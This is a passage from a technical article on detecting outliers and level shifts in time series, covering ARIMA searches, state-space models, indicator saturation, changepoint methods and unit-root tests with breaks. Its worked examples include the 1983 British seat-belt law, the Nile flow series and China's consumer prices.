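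A single random shock of 8 would also produce 18 and then 14. The residuals are 8, 0, 2, 2 and 2, so the statistic is 8.0 for an innovational outlier in the first period and 7.8 for a level shift. A search that adds one event at a time therefore chooses the innovational outlier first. With a critical value of 3, it then finds a level shift of 2.7, but dates it two periods late. Together, the two events reduce the sum of squared residuals from 76 to 1.3, so the analyst would see nothing wrong in the fit. With a critical value of 3.5, the search finds no level shift, and the forecast heads back towards 10.

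Two more observations of 14 would raise the level-shift statistic to 8.2 and correct the choice, but only because this example uses the true coefficient. An estimate from data that included a long stretch at the new level would be too high, and the later residuals would then be too small to correct the choice.

Sánchez and Peña (2003), in *The Identification of Multiple Outliers in ARIMA Models*, identify biased starting estimates, the confusion of level shifts with innovational outliers, and masking as the main weaknesses of existing searches. Their procedure improves the starting estimates, tries to distinguish level shifts from innovational outliers, and tests runs of additive outliers jointly. Joint testing is also the natural solution for the example above, because a regression with both a step and a pulse in the first period fits all five values exactly.

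### The 1983 seat-belt law

The British seat-belt law, which took effect on 31 January 1983, is a good test of these methods because there is strong outside evidence about how long its effect should have lasted. According to Hansard's *seat belts*, the record of a parliamentary debate three years later, the share of drivers and front-seat passengers wearing belts had never exceeded 40 per cent before the law, but immediately rose to around 95 per cent and stayed there. This sudden, lasting change in behaviour should have produced a similar change in casualties.

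#### Estimates that use the date

Harvey and Durbin (1986), in *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties*, estimated the effect of the seat belt law with a structural time-series model instead of an ARIMA model. A structural model adds up components such as a level that drifts from month to month, a seasonal pattern and a step for the law. Blakemore, in *Trial Goes Full Circle*, quotes their official report, which found that 23 per cent fewer car drivers and 20 per cent fewer drivers of light goods vehicles were killed or seriously injured.

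Harvey and Durbin also looked at road users the law did not cover. Casualties rose by 3 per cent among rear-seat passengers and 5 per cent among cyclists, and fell by half a per cent among pedestrians. None of these changes was statistically significant, so a general fall in road danger probably does not explain the drop among drivers.

Peng and Aston (2007), in *The SSM Toolbox for Matlab*, fit a similar model to the logarithm of driver casualties, with the price of petrol as an extra variable. They estimate a step of −0.238 from February 1983, a fall of 21 per cent. The level in their model follows a random walk, so its ordinary monthly changes are as permanent as a level shift, and only size can distinguish the two. The estimated standard deviation of these monthly changes is 0.016. The February 1983 drop is more than fourteen times that, far too large to be an ordinary change.

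#### Searches that do not

The two searches that Balke compared used no information about the law, and they reached different results on whether its effect lasted. Both used the logarithm of the monthly figures, after removing the average for each calendar month.

| | Tsay's search | Combined search |
|---|---|---|
| Event in 1983 | Innovational outlier of −0.285 in February | Level shift of −0.199 in January |
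| Earlier events | None | Level shifts in February 1970 and November 1974 |
| Autoregressive weights | 0.426, 0.308, 0.145 | 0.208, 0.167 |
| Sum of the weights | 0.879 | 0.375 |
| Standard deviation of shocks | 0.073 | 0.067 |

Under the first model, the initial reduction of 25 per cent shrinks to 11 per cent in March 1983, 6 per cent a year after the law began, and 3 per cent in December 1984. Casualties stayed low, so under this model most of the later reduction must come from a run of favourable random shocks.

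The sums of the weights explain why Tsay's search accepted this. In a model whose weights add up to 0.879, a lasting drop of 0.2 leaves residuals of 0.2 × 0.121 = 0.024 a month after the first few months. That is a third of the standard deviation of a shock, and over twenty months it adds up to a statistic of about 1.5. In the combined model, the same drop would leave 0.125 a month, which is about five times as much and almost twice the standard deviation of a shock, so the shift would be easier to detect.

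The combined model also fits better. It has one more coefficient than the other model, but it reduces the shocks' standard deviation from 0.073 to 0.067, which lowers the BIC by roughly 28. Treating each event's date as an estimated parameter would reduce that advantage to about 17, which is still large. Together with the figures on belt wearing, this leaves little doubt that the effect was lasting.

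Its size is less settled. Balke's level shift gives 18 per cent, while Peng and Aston estimate 21 and Harvey and Durbin 23. Part of the gap probably arises because the models make different comparisons. Balke's step measures the new level against the average since November 1974, while a structural model with a drifting level gives more weight to the months around the law. Balke's shift also starts in January, when the law was in force for a single day, whereas Harvey and Durbin allowed for a separate anticipatory effect in that month.

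#### What caused the shifts

Other methods also find a break in 1983, but the explanations for an earlier one differ. An example on RDocumentation, a site that hosts manuals for R packages, fits a seasonal autoregression and attributes a break in 1973 to the oil crisis. Balke dates a shift to November 1974 and links it to energy prices. *fastcpd* (2024), which describes a package for detecting change points, suggests that the earlier of its two breaks may reflect compulsory helmets for motorcyclists in 1973 and 1974, but this is implausible because the series counts car drivers. Any decade has so many candidate events that an analyst can nearly always find one close to a detected date. Checking history is most useful when the proposed cause would have affected this series in particular, by about the observed amount.

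Even the cause of the 1983 shift was disputed. In the debate that Hansard records, the MP Ivan Lawrence argued that the government had ignored new breath-testing machines and a campaign against drink-driving, which arrived at almost the same time as the seat-belt law. He cited a 23 per cent fall in deaths between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m., against 3 per cent for drivers at other hours. The seat-belt law and the drink-driving measures were all meant to last, so a test for a level shift can't separate their effects. A comparison with other road users is more informative, because less drink-driving should also have protected pedestrians and rear-seat passengers. Harvey and Durbin found no significant fall in the number of either group killed or seriously injured.

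## Other ways to detect shifts and outliers

The searches described so far fit an ARIMA model and look for events in its residuals, so anything that distorts the model also weakens the search. A state-space model instead gives the level its own random shocks, which the analyst can inspect directly. Indicator saturation includes a candidate variable for every date. Changepoint methods split the series into segments with different means.

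The annual flow of the Nile at Aswan from 1871 to 1970 is a useful series for comparing detection methods. Flow averaged 1,098 (in units of 100 million cubic metres) from 1871 to 1898 and 850 from 1899 to 1970, a drop of 248. SAS's *Detection of Level Changes in the Nile River Data* attributes the drop partly to the weather and partly to the start of work on a dam at Aswan. It also lists 1877 and 1913 as strong candidates for additive outliers.

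### State-space models

The simplest state-space model for a series like this is the local level model:

yₜ = μₜ + εₜ

μₜ₊₁ = μₜ + ηₜ

Here μₜ is the unobserved level. The shock εₜ affects one observation, and ηₜ moves the level permanently. An unusually large εₜ is an additive outlier, and an unusually large ηₜ is a level shift. Larger models add a slope and a seasonal pattern, each with its own shocks.

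To search for events, the analyst

1. estimates the variances of the shocks by maximum likelihood;
2. runs the Kalman filter, which moves forward through the series and updates the estimated level after each observation;
3. runs a smoother, which moves backward and revises the estimates using later observations;
4. divides each smoothed shock by its standard deviation.

The results are called auxiliary residuals, and Harvey and Koopman proposed plotting them in 1992. *Diagnosing shocks in time series* (de Jong and Penzer, 1998) showed that a single run of the filter and smoother gives test statistics for several kinds of event. According to SAS's *Outlier Detection*, the program tests for an additive outlier by deleting the observation, estimating it from the rest of the series, and checking whether the gap between the two values is too large to be due to chance.

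#### The Nile in 1899

PyFlux's *Gaussian Local Level models* gives estimated variances of 15,099 for the observation and 1,469 for the level. The ratio of the two, 0.097, determines how quickly the model discounts old data. In a long series, the weight α on the latest observation satisfies

α²/(1 − α) = 0.097

which gives α = 0.267. The estimated level is therefore a weighted average in which the latest year counts for 27 per cent and each earlier year for 73 per cent as much as the year after it.

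The test for a shift in 1899 compares two such averages, one going back from 1898 and one going forward from 1899. They are about 1,133 and 818, so the estimated shift is about −315. Each average has an error variance of 0.267 × 15,099 = 4,032, and the level's ordinary change between the two years has a variance of 1,469. The standard error is the square root of 2 × 4,032 + 1,469, or 97.6. SAS reports the same result from its own program, a shift of −315.7 with a standard error of 97.6.

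The surrounding years imply a flow of about 862 for 1913, but the recorded flow was 456. The gap is about 3.0 times its standard deviation.

The shift estimate exceeds the 248-unit difference in averages because it depends mostly on the years around 1899, and flows in the mid-1890s were high. The estimate is also much less certain, with a t-statistic of −3.2 in the local level model, compared with −8.7 and a standard error of 28 if the level is constant on each side of 1899.

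SAS calls the shift "easily detected" because its p-value is 0.0012. But a search over 100 dates would produce a p-value this small up to 12 per cent of the time in a series without a shift, and the test statistic of −3.2 is smaller in absolute value than the Census Bureau's default critical value of 3.81.

The weak result comes from the shift, which inflates the estimated variance of the level, just as it inflated the autoregressive coefficient in Balke's simulations. The correlation between neighbouring years falls from 0.50 to 0.16 after subtracting the separate averages before and after the 1899 drop, so the level shows little sign of drifting apart from that drop. An analyst who finds a candidate shift should therefore add a step to the model and re-estimate the variances before judging the shift.

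The local level model has the same problem because it is an ARIMA(0,1,1) model in another form, with θ = 1 − α = 0.733. Its one-step prediction errors have a standard deviation of 143.5, so the formula from the ARIMA search again gives the level shift a standard error of 143.5 × √(1 − 0.733²) = 97.6.

#### Exports to Latin America

State-space models are more useful when several components change at once. *Detecting shocks* (Atkinson, Koopman and Shephard, 1997) studies quarterly American exports to Latin America from 1966 to 1983, using a model with a changing slope and a fixed seasonal pattern. Exports dipped sharply in the 13th and 24th quarters. In the ordinary residuals, an equally large positive value follows each dip, and the largest residual is in quarter 25, when exports were only recovering. The auxiliary residuals for the observation show the two dips clearly.

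Adding a pulse for each dip cut the estimated standard deviation of the observation shocks from 0.056 to 0.033 but hardly changed that of the slope shocks. The residuals also passed a normality test that they had failed without the pulses.

Changes in slope were harder to date, because the auxiliary residuals for the slope vary too smoothly to single out one quarter. Atkinson and colleagues instead measure how much an event at each date would change the estimated variances, using an approximation that avoids refitting the model. However, the approximation indicated an appreciable effect for a slope change in quarter 36 that proved negligible when they re-estimated the model.

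Auxiliary residuals are a good choice for a series with a drifting level, a changing seasonal pattern or missing values, especially if the analyst wants to know which component an event affected. The tests assume normally distributed shocks and reasonable variance estimates.

### Indicator saturation

Indicator saturation begins with more variables than a regression can hold. A series of 100 observations has 100 possible pulses, and a model containing all of them would fit perfectly and reveal nothing. Santos, Hendry and Johansen (2008), in *Automatic selection of indicators in a fully saturated regression*, solve this by adding the pulses in blocks. In the simplest version, the analyst

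1. adds a pulse for every date in the first half of the series and records the significant ones;
2. removes them all and does the same for the second half;
3. puts the recorded pulses into one model and keeps those that are still significant.

In step 1, each pulse fits its own observation exactly, so only the second half of the data determines the mean and the variance. A pulse is significant if its observation is too far from the mean of the second half.

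#### How many false events to expect

If a series has no outliers, each of its T pulses is significant by chance with probability α, so the procedure retains about αT pulses. With 100 pulses and α at 1 per cent, that is about one false outlier per series. Santos and colleagues confirmed this by simulating 10,000 series of 100 observations, in which the procedure retained 1.01 per cent of the pulses. Many users set α to 1/T, which gives an average of one false outlier per series, whatever its length.

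This standard is looser than the Census Bureau's default critical values. At the 1 per cent level, the false outliers also lower the estimated variance by about 7.5 per cent in a long series.

The expected number of false outliers also depends on the distribution of the shocks. Santos and colleagues tried a distribution with much heavier tails, using 300 observations, and saw little evidence that the procedure kept too many pulses. Their conclusion is reasonable for a critical value of 2, where the procedure kept 15.6 pulses on average, compared with about 14 expected with normal shocks. But at 2.5 it kept 8.1, about twice the number expected with normal shocks.

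#### From pulses to steps

Pulses are poorly suited to level shifts. In the Nile series, the mean of the last 50 years is 854. Testing the first 50 years against that mean at the 1 per cent level flags 1913 and 11 of the 28 years before 1899 as outliers. Testing the second half produces none. In the combined regression, only 1879, 1894, 1895 and 1913 remain significant, so the procedure represents a lasting drop of 248 units as four isolated outliers.

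*Detecting Location Shifts during Model Selection by Step-Indicator Saturation* (Castle, Doornik and colleagues, 2015) therefore uses a step for every date. Steps at neighbouring dates are almost identical, which makes a shift harder to detect. With a full block of steps in the model, the coefficient on each one is the difference between two neighbouring observations. Its variance is 2σ², so a shift of 4σ has an expected t-statistic of only 4/√2 = 2.8, however long the shift lasts.

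The remedy is to delete the least significant step, refit the model and repeat. As the unnecessary steps disappear, each remaining coefficient becomes a comparison between averages over more observations. Sequential deletion increased the share of series in which the procedure kept the correct step, from 60 to 93 per cent for a shift of 4σ lasting 35 of 100 observations, and from 16 to 56 per cent for a shift of 2σ.

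Many of the remaining misses are small errors in dating the shift. For a 2σ shift after ten observations, a more elaborate search in the program Autometrics dated the shift exactly in 59 per cent of series and to within three periods in 92 per cent.

Castle and colleagues also tried least angle regression, which adds variables to a model one at a time. It found the correct steps more often than step saturation did, but in series with two temporary shifts it also kept about 16 per cent of the irrelevant steps, compared with less than 5 per cent for step saturation.

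#### Results for seasonal series

Monthly economic series are a harder test because both the level and the seasonal pattern may drift. In *Outlier Detection in Structural Time Series Models* (working paper 2014, journal version 2016), Marczak and Proietti add indicator saturation to a state-space model that allows for both kinds of drift. They simulated 1,000 series of 144 months for each case, with one event in the middle of each series. The table shows how often the procedure detected the event. Event sizes are in standard deviations of the one-step prediction error.

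| Size of event | Additive outlier, using pulses | Level shift, using steps | Level shift, using steps with sequential deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14% | 14% | 71% |
| 4 | 85% | 61% | 87% |
| 7 | 99.9% | 89% | 91% |
| 14 | 98% | 94% | 94% |

False detections were rare. In the series with an event of size 7, the procedure kept at most 0.04 per cent of the irrelevant indicators, compared with the 0.7 per cent that α = 1/144 implies. Marczak and Proietti estimated the variances before adding any indicators and then held them fixed, so the event probably inflated the variances and made every test stricter. When the variances were re-estimated within each block, the detection rate for additive outliers fell only slightly, to 96 per cent, but level shifts were detected very poorly.

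The blocks can also make the search miss an event. An additive outlier is the same as a step up followed by a step down. If the outlier is at the boundary between two blocks, the first round never tests the two steps together. In that case, step saturation found less than 7 per cent of the steps needed to describe an outlier of size 7 or 14, compared with 65 to 70 per cent for outliers elsewhere when it used sequential deletion. The analyst should therefore repeat the search with different block boundaries and include pulses as well as steps.

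Marczak and Proietti also applied the method to industrial production in five European countries. For Italy, the pulses represent the financial crisis as eight separate negative outliers from December 2008 to July 2009, after which production returns to normal. The steps represent it as a level shift in December 2008, the same month in which TRAMO and X-13 find one. For Spain, TRAMO and X-13 find only a level shift in December 2008, while step saturation with sequential deletion finds one in October instead. Without sequential deletion, step saturation finds no lasting shift at the end of 2008, but it does find a rise every August from 2009 that reverses in September. These repeated August outliers suggest that the seasonal pattern changed, which none of the standard event types can represent.

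Indicator saturation suits regressions with explanatory variables and several possible shifts, because it considers many events together and needs no minimum distance between them. In simulations by Castle, Doornik and Hendry, pulses detected up to 20 shifts in 100 observations. The baseline model still has to be correct. When a series has a linear trend, Climate Econometrics' *Indicator saturation to detect structural breaks in time series* keeps that trend in the model throughout the search. Without it, the procedure could fit a succession of false shifts to a steady rise.

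### Changepoint methods

A changepoint method treats the series as a sequence of segments, each with its own mean. It chooses the number of segments and their boundaries by minimising a total cost:

cost = Σ over segments of [min over θ of Σ γ(yₜ; θ) + β]

Here θ is the level of a segment, γ is the loss from an observation that differs from θ, and β is a penalty for each segment. Without the penalty, the best solution would put every observation in its own segment.

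The usual loss is the squared error, γ = (y − θ)², and a common penalty is 2σ² ln n, where n is the length of the series. For the Nile series, splitting the data in 1899 reduces the sum of squares by about 1,238,000. With σ² = 16,300, the penalty is about 150,000, so the method accepts the split.

A series of 100 observations has 2⁹⁹ possible segmentations, but the program doesn't need to try them all. It moves through the data and records the lowest cost so far for each possible current level θ:

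Qₜ(θ) = min{Qₜ₋₁(θ), Qₜ₋₁ + β} + γ(yₜ; θ)

The first option continues the current segment. The second starts a new one after the best segmentation of the earlier data, whose cost is Qₜ₋₁.

#### Why one outlier becomes two changes

Suppose a series of 100 observations has a mean of 0 and σ = 1, except for one value of 10. The penalty for each extra segment is 2 ln 100 = 9.2. Leaving the outlier in a single long segment adds about 10² = 100 to the squared error. Giving it its own segment removes almost all of this error but requires two extra segments, for a penalty of 18.4. The method therefore reports a jump up and a jump back down, as it would for any isolated outlier larger than about √18.4 = 4.3 standard deviations.

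A loss that grows more slowly raises this threshold but does not remove it. The Huber loss is quadratic up to a distance K and linear beyond it. With K = 1.345 and the same penalty, an outlier must be about 7.5 standard deviations from the mean to get its own segment. Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016) prove in *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers* that with any unbounded loss of this kind, a sufficiently extreme value always creates two false changes.

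They recommend the biweight loss, which stops growing at K²:

γ(y; θ) = min{(y − θ)², K²}

With K = 3, a single observation can add at most 9 to the loss, so isolating one never reduces the loss enough to offset the 18.4 penalty. The table shows how much the method reduces the loss by giving a run of extreme values its own segment.

| Extreme values in a row | Saving with squared error | Saving with biweight loss, K = 3 |
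|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 9 |
| 10, 10 | 200 | 18 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 300 | 27 |
| 10, 20, 30 | 1,200 | 9 |

Under the biweight loss, three similar values are enough to start a new segment, but three extreme values that differ widely are not, because no single level fits more than one of them. This makes sense because a faulty sensor often produces scattered readings, while a real shift produces consistent ones.

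The drawback is that the method cannot recognise very short segments. Every segment it finds must be longer than β/K² observations, so K and β together determine how many consistent observations are needed to count as a shift.

#### Results and the cost of waiting

Fearnhead and Rigaill compared the losses on simulated series with heavy-tailed noise. The biweight loss usually estimated the level most accurately when the tails were heavy, and lost little accuracy when the noise was close to normal. It did badly in one scenario, where short segments alternated between two levels, because it could treat every other segment as a group of outliers. The Huber loss recovered the segments more consistently.

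They also simulated DNA measurements with ten true changes in 4,000 observations. The biweight loss generally did better than removing outliers and then using squared error, which in turn did much better than using squared error on the raw data.

Another of their examples uses measurements from a probe lowered into a borehole, where the level changes as the probe enters a different layer of rock. The probe sometimes malfunctions and gives a run of very low readings. With K = 2σ and β = 70σ², the method detected all the obvious changes and didn't mistake any malfunctions for changes. But with these settings a segment must contain at least 18 observations. When Fearnhead and Rigaill fed in the data one observation at a time, the method took 21 to 27 observations to detect most changes, and 40 to detect the last one. That delay is acceptable for a sensor that takes frequent readings, but for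 monthly sales it would be about two years or more.

#### Bai and Perron's tests

Econometricians often use tests that Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron introduced in 1998. These also divide the sample by minimising squared errors, but they can detect changes in any regression coefficient, not just the mean. The analyst sets a minimum segment length, often 15 per cent of the sample, and finds the best break dates for each possible number of breaks. The tests then compare no breaks with one or more, one break with two, and so on. Their critical values account for choosing the dates from the data, and the tests can allow for correlated errors.

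With 100 observations, a minimum segment length of 15 prevents a single outlier from becoming its own segment but doesn't remove its influence. Placing a 15-observation segment around a value 20 standard deviations from the mean still reduces the sum of squares by about 20²/15 = 27. The tests work best for a few well-separated breaks in data without extreme outliers. They cannot place a break in the last 14 observations, where a forecaster most needs to find one.

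#### Autocorrelation and outliers together

The borehole example needed a penalty of 70σ² because its noise was autocorrelated, which produces long spells above or below the mean that look like segments. In the AR(1) with coefficient 0.5, autocorrelation triples the variance of a long average, so the penalty should be about three times as large as for independent noise.

Autocorrelation also affects the estimate of σ. In their simulations, Fearnhead and Rigaill estimate σ from the median absolute deviation of period-to-period changes. Neighbouring values in this AR(1) are similar, so the changes are small and the method underestimates the variance by half. Together, the two errors make the penalty about six times too small. Fearnhead and Rigaill recommend trying a range of penalties, and setting the penalty on a small training set if the analyst has many similar series.

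Fried (2008), in *Robust Shift Detection in Time-Varying Autoregressive Processes*, uses a simpler test that compares the median of a window of observations just before a date with the median of a window just after it. The test divides the difference by a robust measure of variability and adjusts the threshold for autocorrelation. A median of nine observations can tolerate four outliers, but the test uses only the observations in those windows, so it has less power to detect a small shift that lasts for years.

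Several newer methods are designed for data that arrive continuously. *Fast Online Changepoint Detection via Functional Pruning CUSUM statistics* (2021) includes a version that uses the biweight loss. *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection* (2026) addresses autocorrelated data, and *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination* (2026) addresses outliers and heavy tails.

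*CHASM* (2026) includes a test with both problems at once. It simulates pairs of series that depend on their own and each other's past values, and replaces between 0 and 40 per cent of the random shocks with shocks that have three times the standard deviation. The test is demanding in that 40 per cent is far more contamination than most economic series contain, but fewer than a third of the replacement shocks are more than three ordinary standard deviations from zero. The replacements are also innovational outliers, because they enter through the model's random shocks, so the test doesn't show how a method would handle an additive outlier such as a misprint.

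When an ordinary monthly or quarterly series is strongly autocorrelated, modeling the autocorrelation explicitly is safer. The analyst can run an ARIMA search from more than one starting model, as Balke did, or estimate the autoregressive coefficient robustly before looking for shifts, as Chakar and colleagues did.

### Choosing a method

| Data | Suitable method | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
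| Monthly or quarterly series with stable autocorrelation and a few events | ARIMA search | Try more than one starting model |
| Drifting level, changing seasonal pattern or missing values | Auxiliary residuals from a state-space model | Re-estimate the variances after adding an event |
| Regression with several possible shifts, some close together | Step and pulse saturation | Use sequential deletion and vary the blocks |
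| Regression with a few well-separated breaks and no extreme outliers | Bai and Perron's tests | Check the ends of the sample separately |
| Long series with many outliers and little autocorrelation | Changepoint method with biweight loss | Set the minimum segment length deliberately |
| Frequent readings with both outliers and autocorrelation | Comparison of local medians, or biweight loss with a larger penalty | Set the threshold on similar data |

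## What a detected shift says about structural change

A search gives the date, type and size of an event, but not its cause. A forecaster needs to know the cause to judge what comes next. For example, a festival that disturbed last February's figures will disturb later ones too, whereas a clerical error will not.

### Four explanations for a flagged date

| Explanation | Evidence in its favour | What it says about the process |
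|---|---|---|
| Data error or redefinition | The survey changed at that date, and other measures of the same quantity did not move | Nothing |
| One-off event | A strike, storm or crash at that date, after which the series returned to its earlier path | Unchanged |
| Variable missing from the model | Similar events recur, and disappear once the model includes the variable | Unchanged, but the baseline model is incomplete |
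| Lasting change in the process | The new level persists, and related series move with it | Changed |

The type of event detected narrows the possible causes. A single misprint can't produce a level shift, but a new survey definition can, and it leaves the same step in the data as a real change. Only outside records can distinguish the two, as they did for the 1982 drop in American retailers' income. To check whether more than the mean has changed, the analyst can fit the model separately to the data before and after the shift and compare the coefficients.

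### Looking for causes in sixty series

Burman and Otto (1988), in *Outliers in Time Series*, looked for the causes of outliers in 60 monthly Census Bureau series, most from the 1960s to the early 1980s. They compared the outliers' dates with a government chronology of economic events and with regional weather records. They repeated each search 13 times, first without the last three years of data and then adding three months at a time. They called an outlier "consistently identified" if it appeared in every run.

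The pattern was clearest in construction. Of 59 outliers in series such as housing starts and building permits, 45 fell between December and February, three times as many as an even spread over the year would give. Burman and Otto linked 37 of the 44 consistently identified outliers to extreme weather, mostly unusual cold. But they also found that some extremely cold months had produced no outlier in any series, so the link is looser than it appears from the 37 matches. One possible reason is that builders send workers home on freezing mornings, and a monthly average temperature is a poor measure of how many such mornings there were.

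Winter outliers could also mean that construction is more erratic in winter. If the standard deviation of winter shocks is 1.5 times the one the program uses, a critical value of 3 works like a value of 2 in those months and flags about 5 per cent of ordinary winter figures. Burman and Otto suggested looking into models whose variance differs between months.

The evidence from strikes is stronger. National dock strikes produced large outliers in 1969 and 1971 in all the foreign-trade series except those for Canada, whose goods can travel overland. Shipments of farm machinery dipped in October of 1970, 1973 and 1976, when International Harvester renegotiated its three-year labour contract. A model that treats these dips as one-off events is missing a variable for the contract cycle, and a forecaster in 1976 had good reason to watch for another dip in October 1979.

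The one lasting shift they identified with confidence was the fall in variety-store sales in 1976, after a large chain, W. T. Grant, had closed down. Chen and Liu later put the fall at 16 per cent. It doesn't necessarily mean that Americans bought less, because Grant's customers may have gone to shops that the series doesn't cover.

Burman and Otto think they found so few level shifts because the Census Bureau adjusts its earlier figures when it changes how it collects data. Their method probably contributed, since their program searched only for additive outliers and they looked for level shifts by hand.

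Their counts add up to 182 outliers, and they found an outside cause for 97. A critical value of 3 would produce about 35 false alarms in the roughly 13,000 monthly figures even if every shock were normally distributed. Chance could therefore explain many of the other 85 outliers. Most of the unexplained outliers in the retail, wholesale and foreign-trade series had test statistics below 4, which is consistent with chance.

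### A missing holiday in China's prices

Wang, Chen and Tu (2018), in *Analyzing China's Consumer Price Index Comparatively with that of United States*, fitted 81 seasonal ARIMA models to China's monthly price index from January 2002 to November 2016. They ran Chen and Liu's outlier search on each model, and 96 per cent of the outliers it flagged were in January or February.

The reason is the Spring Festival, the lunar new year, which falls between 21 January and 20 February. Food prices rise around the holiday because demand peaks while supply is low. A seasonal model forecasts the increase for the same month as the year before. When the festival moves from January to February, its forecasts for both months are wrong.

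Commentators made the same mistake in early 2015. The festival fell in January in 2014 but in February in 2015, so the annual inflation rate for January 2015 compared an ordinary January with a festive one. When that rate dropped to 0.8 per cent, from 1.5 per cent in December, many of them spoke of deflation.

Wang and colleagues added variables for the share of the festival period that falls in each month. Their best model has one variable for the four days before the festival and another for the twelve days starting with it. In 2014 the festival was on 31 January, so the first variable is 1 for January, and the second is 1/12 for January and 11/12 for February.

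These variables reduced the number of outliers across the 81 models from about 500 (the paper gives both 474 and 575) to 58. Many of the remaining outliers were in February 2008, when snowstorms hit the part of southern China that supplies much of the country's pork and vegetables. Adding a pulse for that month reduced the total to 24, and none of these were in the 41 best models.

A separate pulse for every flagged month would also have removed the outliers, but it would not have helped forecast the next February. The festival variables do help, because the calendar is known years ahead. Together with the 2008 pulse, they cut the one-month forecast error by about 25 per cent over the years 2009 to 2016. That figure somewhat overstates the improvement, since Wang and colleagues chose the length of the festival period partly by how well it forecast those same years.

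### Finding a story for any date

Balke and Fomby (1991), in *Large Shocks, Small Shocks, and Economic Fluctuations*, searched fifteen quarterly American series from 1947 to 1990 and tried to match each event with history. They found three lasting shifts in consumer price inflation:

| Date | Change in quarterly inflation | Event they list |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 1967 | +0.7 percentage points | Vietnam War |
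| First quarter of 1973 | +0.9 points | Expansion under President Nixon, food prices |
| Fourth quarter of 1982 | −1.1 points | Disinflation under Paul Volcker |

A broader price index shifts within one quarter of each date, and manufacturing wages shift at the last two, so an error in one index is unlikely to explain the shifts. But Balke and Fomby doubt that the first two shifts reflect single events, and think the search more likely detected a general acceleration in prices. Of the shapes the search can fit, a step is the closest to a rise spread over several quarters, so the exact date means little.

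Large shifts don't always come with an explanation. Balke and Fomby list no event for any of their five shifts in money supply growth. One of these, a 1987 drop of 2.2 percentage points a quarter in the growth of M1 (cash and current accounts), is about seven times its standard error.

Analysts can easily underestimate how many detected shifts would match a notable event by chance. Suppose a chronology lists one such event a year, evenly spaced, and the analyst accepts any match within one quarter either way. A shift in a randomly chosen quarter would then have a three in four chance of matching an event.

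Balke and Fomby associate well over half the outliers in output and employment with business cycles, mainly recessions. But the eight recessions in the period they study, together with the quarters just before and after them, cover about a third of that period, so some outliers would fall in or near a recession by chance. Economists also date recessions from falls in output and employment, so attributing a drop to a recession describes the drop more than it explains it.

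Wang and colleagues found seven events in American consumer prices and gave explanations for five, including hurricanes in September 2005 and the financial crisis in late 2008. They attributed an outlier in June 2009 to a government scheme that paid drivers to trade in old cars, but the scheme covered only purchases from July onward.

A proposed cause is more credible if it also correctly predicts which series should not shift. The dock strikes pass this test because trade with Canada was unaffected. An analyst can also mix the detected dates with randomly chosen ones and ask a colleague to explain them all. If the colleague explains the random dates just as easily, the explanations for the detected dates are weak evidence.

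Several events can have a common explanation that is not apparent from any one of them. Six of the eleven events in M1 growth fall between 1979 and 1982, some positive and some negative, and all temporary. The Federal Reserve had changed how it conducted monetary policy, and financial markets were being deregulated. The simplest explanation is that shocks became larger for a few years, which is also a structural change, but in the variance rather than the mean.

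### Can a few breaks imitate a unit root?

A detected shift is hardest to attribute when the series may have a unit root, because ordinary shocks to a unit-root series also have permanent effects. If national output has a unit root, the production lost in a recession lowers every later forecast. Otherwise output returns to its trend, and the forecast should too.

The standard check, the Dickey-Fuller test, fits the regression

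Δyₜ = μ + βt + αyₜ₋₁ + lagged changes + aₜ

where Δyₜ is the change in the series and βt is a trend. With a unit root, α is zero. If the series returns to its trend, α is negative, because high values tend to precede falls. The test rejects the unit root when the t-statistic for α is far enough below zero.

In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested 14 annual American series ending in 1970 and could not reject a unit root in 13 of them, as *Unit Roots, Structural Breaks and Trends* recounts. Perron (1989), in *The Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, argued that the standard unit-root test is unreliable when a stable series contains one large break.

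The cause is the same bias that distorts outlier searches. For example, if an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.4 and a variance of 1 has a level shift of 5 halfway through, Balke's formula gives an estimated coefficient of about 0.92, so α appears to be −0.08 instead of −0.6. With 100 observations, the t-statistic is then about −2.1. The critical value for the version of the test without a trend is about −2.9, so the test fails to reject a unit root even though the series doesn't have one.

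To address this, Perron added the break to the regression, as a step, a change in slope or both. His test allows for the break whether or not there is a unit root, so it takes the crash of 1929 as given and tests whether all the other shocks had permanent effects. The working-paper version, *The Great Crash, the Oil Prices and the Unit Root Hypothesis* (1987), rejects a unit root for 11 of the 14 series. It also rejects one for postwar quarterly output, after allowing for slower growth from 1973. Perron concluded that only the 1929 crash and the 1973 oil shock had lasting effects.

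#### The objection about dates

Zivot and Andrews (1990), in *Further Evidence on the Great Crash, the Oil Price Shock*, objected that Perron had treated the two dates as independent of the data, even though a chart of American output shows where it falls. They run the test at every date, keep the result least favourable to a unit root, and compare it with a stricter threshold that allows for this choice. For a break in level, the 5 per cent threshold moves from about −3.8 to −4.8.

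Glynn, Perera and Verma (2007), in *Unit Root Tests and Structural Breaks*, collect the results, including those of Robin Lumsdaine and David Papell, who allowed for two breaks:

| Study | Breaks allowed | Series in which the test rejects a unit root |
|---|---|---|
| Nelson and Plosser | None | 1 of 14 |
| Perron | One, in 1929 | 11 of 14 |
| Zivot and Andrews | One, date estimated | 3 of 13 |
| Lumsdaine and Papell | Two, dates estimated | 5 |

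When Perron added the 1929 break, the test result changed from not rejecting a unit root to rejecting one for at least ten series. At least seven changed back when Zivot and Andrews estimated the break date. The three that did not change back were industrial production, nominal output and real output. For these, Zivot and Andrews found stronger evidence against a unit root than Perron had.

Carrion-i-Silvestre, Kim and Perron (2007), in *GLS-based unit root tests with multiple structural breaks*, point out that the Zivot-Andrews test allows for a break only if there is no unit root. A series with both a unit root and a break therefore fits neither of the test's hypotheses. According to Glynn and colleagues, later work showed that the test can wrongly reject the unit root in such a series, so a rejection is weaker evidence for a stable series than it looks. Junsoo Lee and Mark Strazicich designed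 a test in 2003 that allows for two breaks whether or not the series has a unit root.

Both objections are sound. The 1929 crash was hardly an arbitrary choice of break date, so the strict threshold probably overcorrects, but Perron's threshold doesn't correct for the choice at all. For most of the series, the test result depends on how the analyst treats that one date, so roughly sixty to a hundred annual observations can't establish whether there is a unit root, and failing to reject one is not evidence that it exists.

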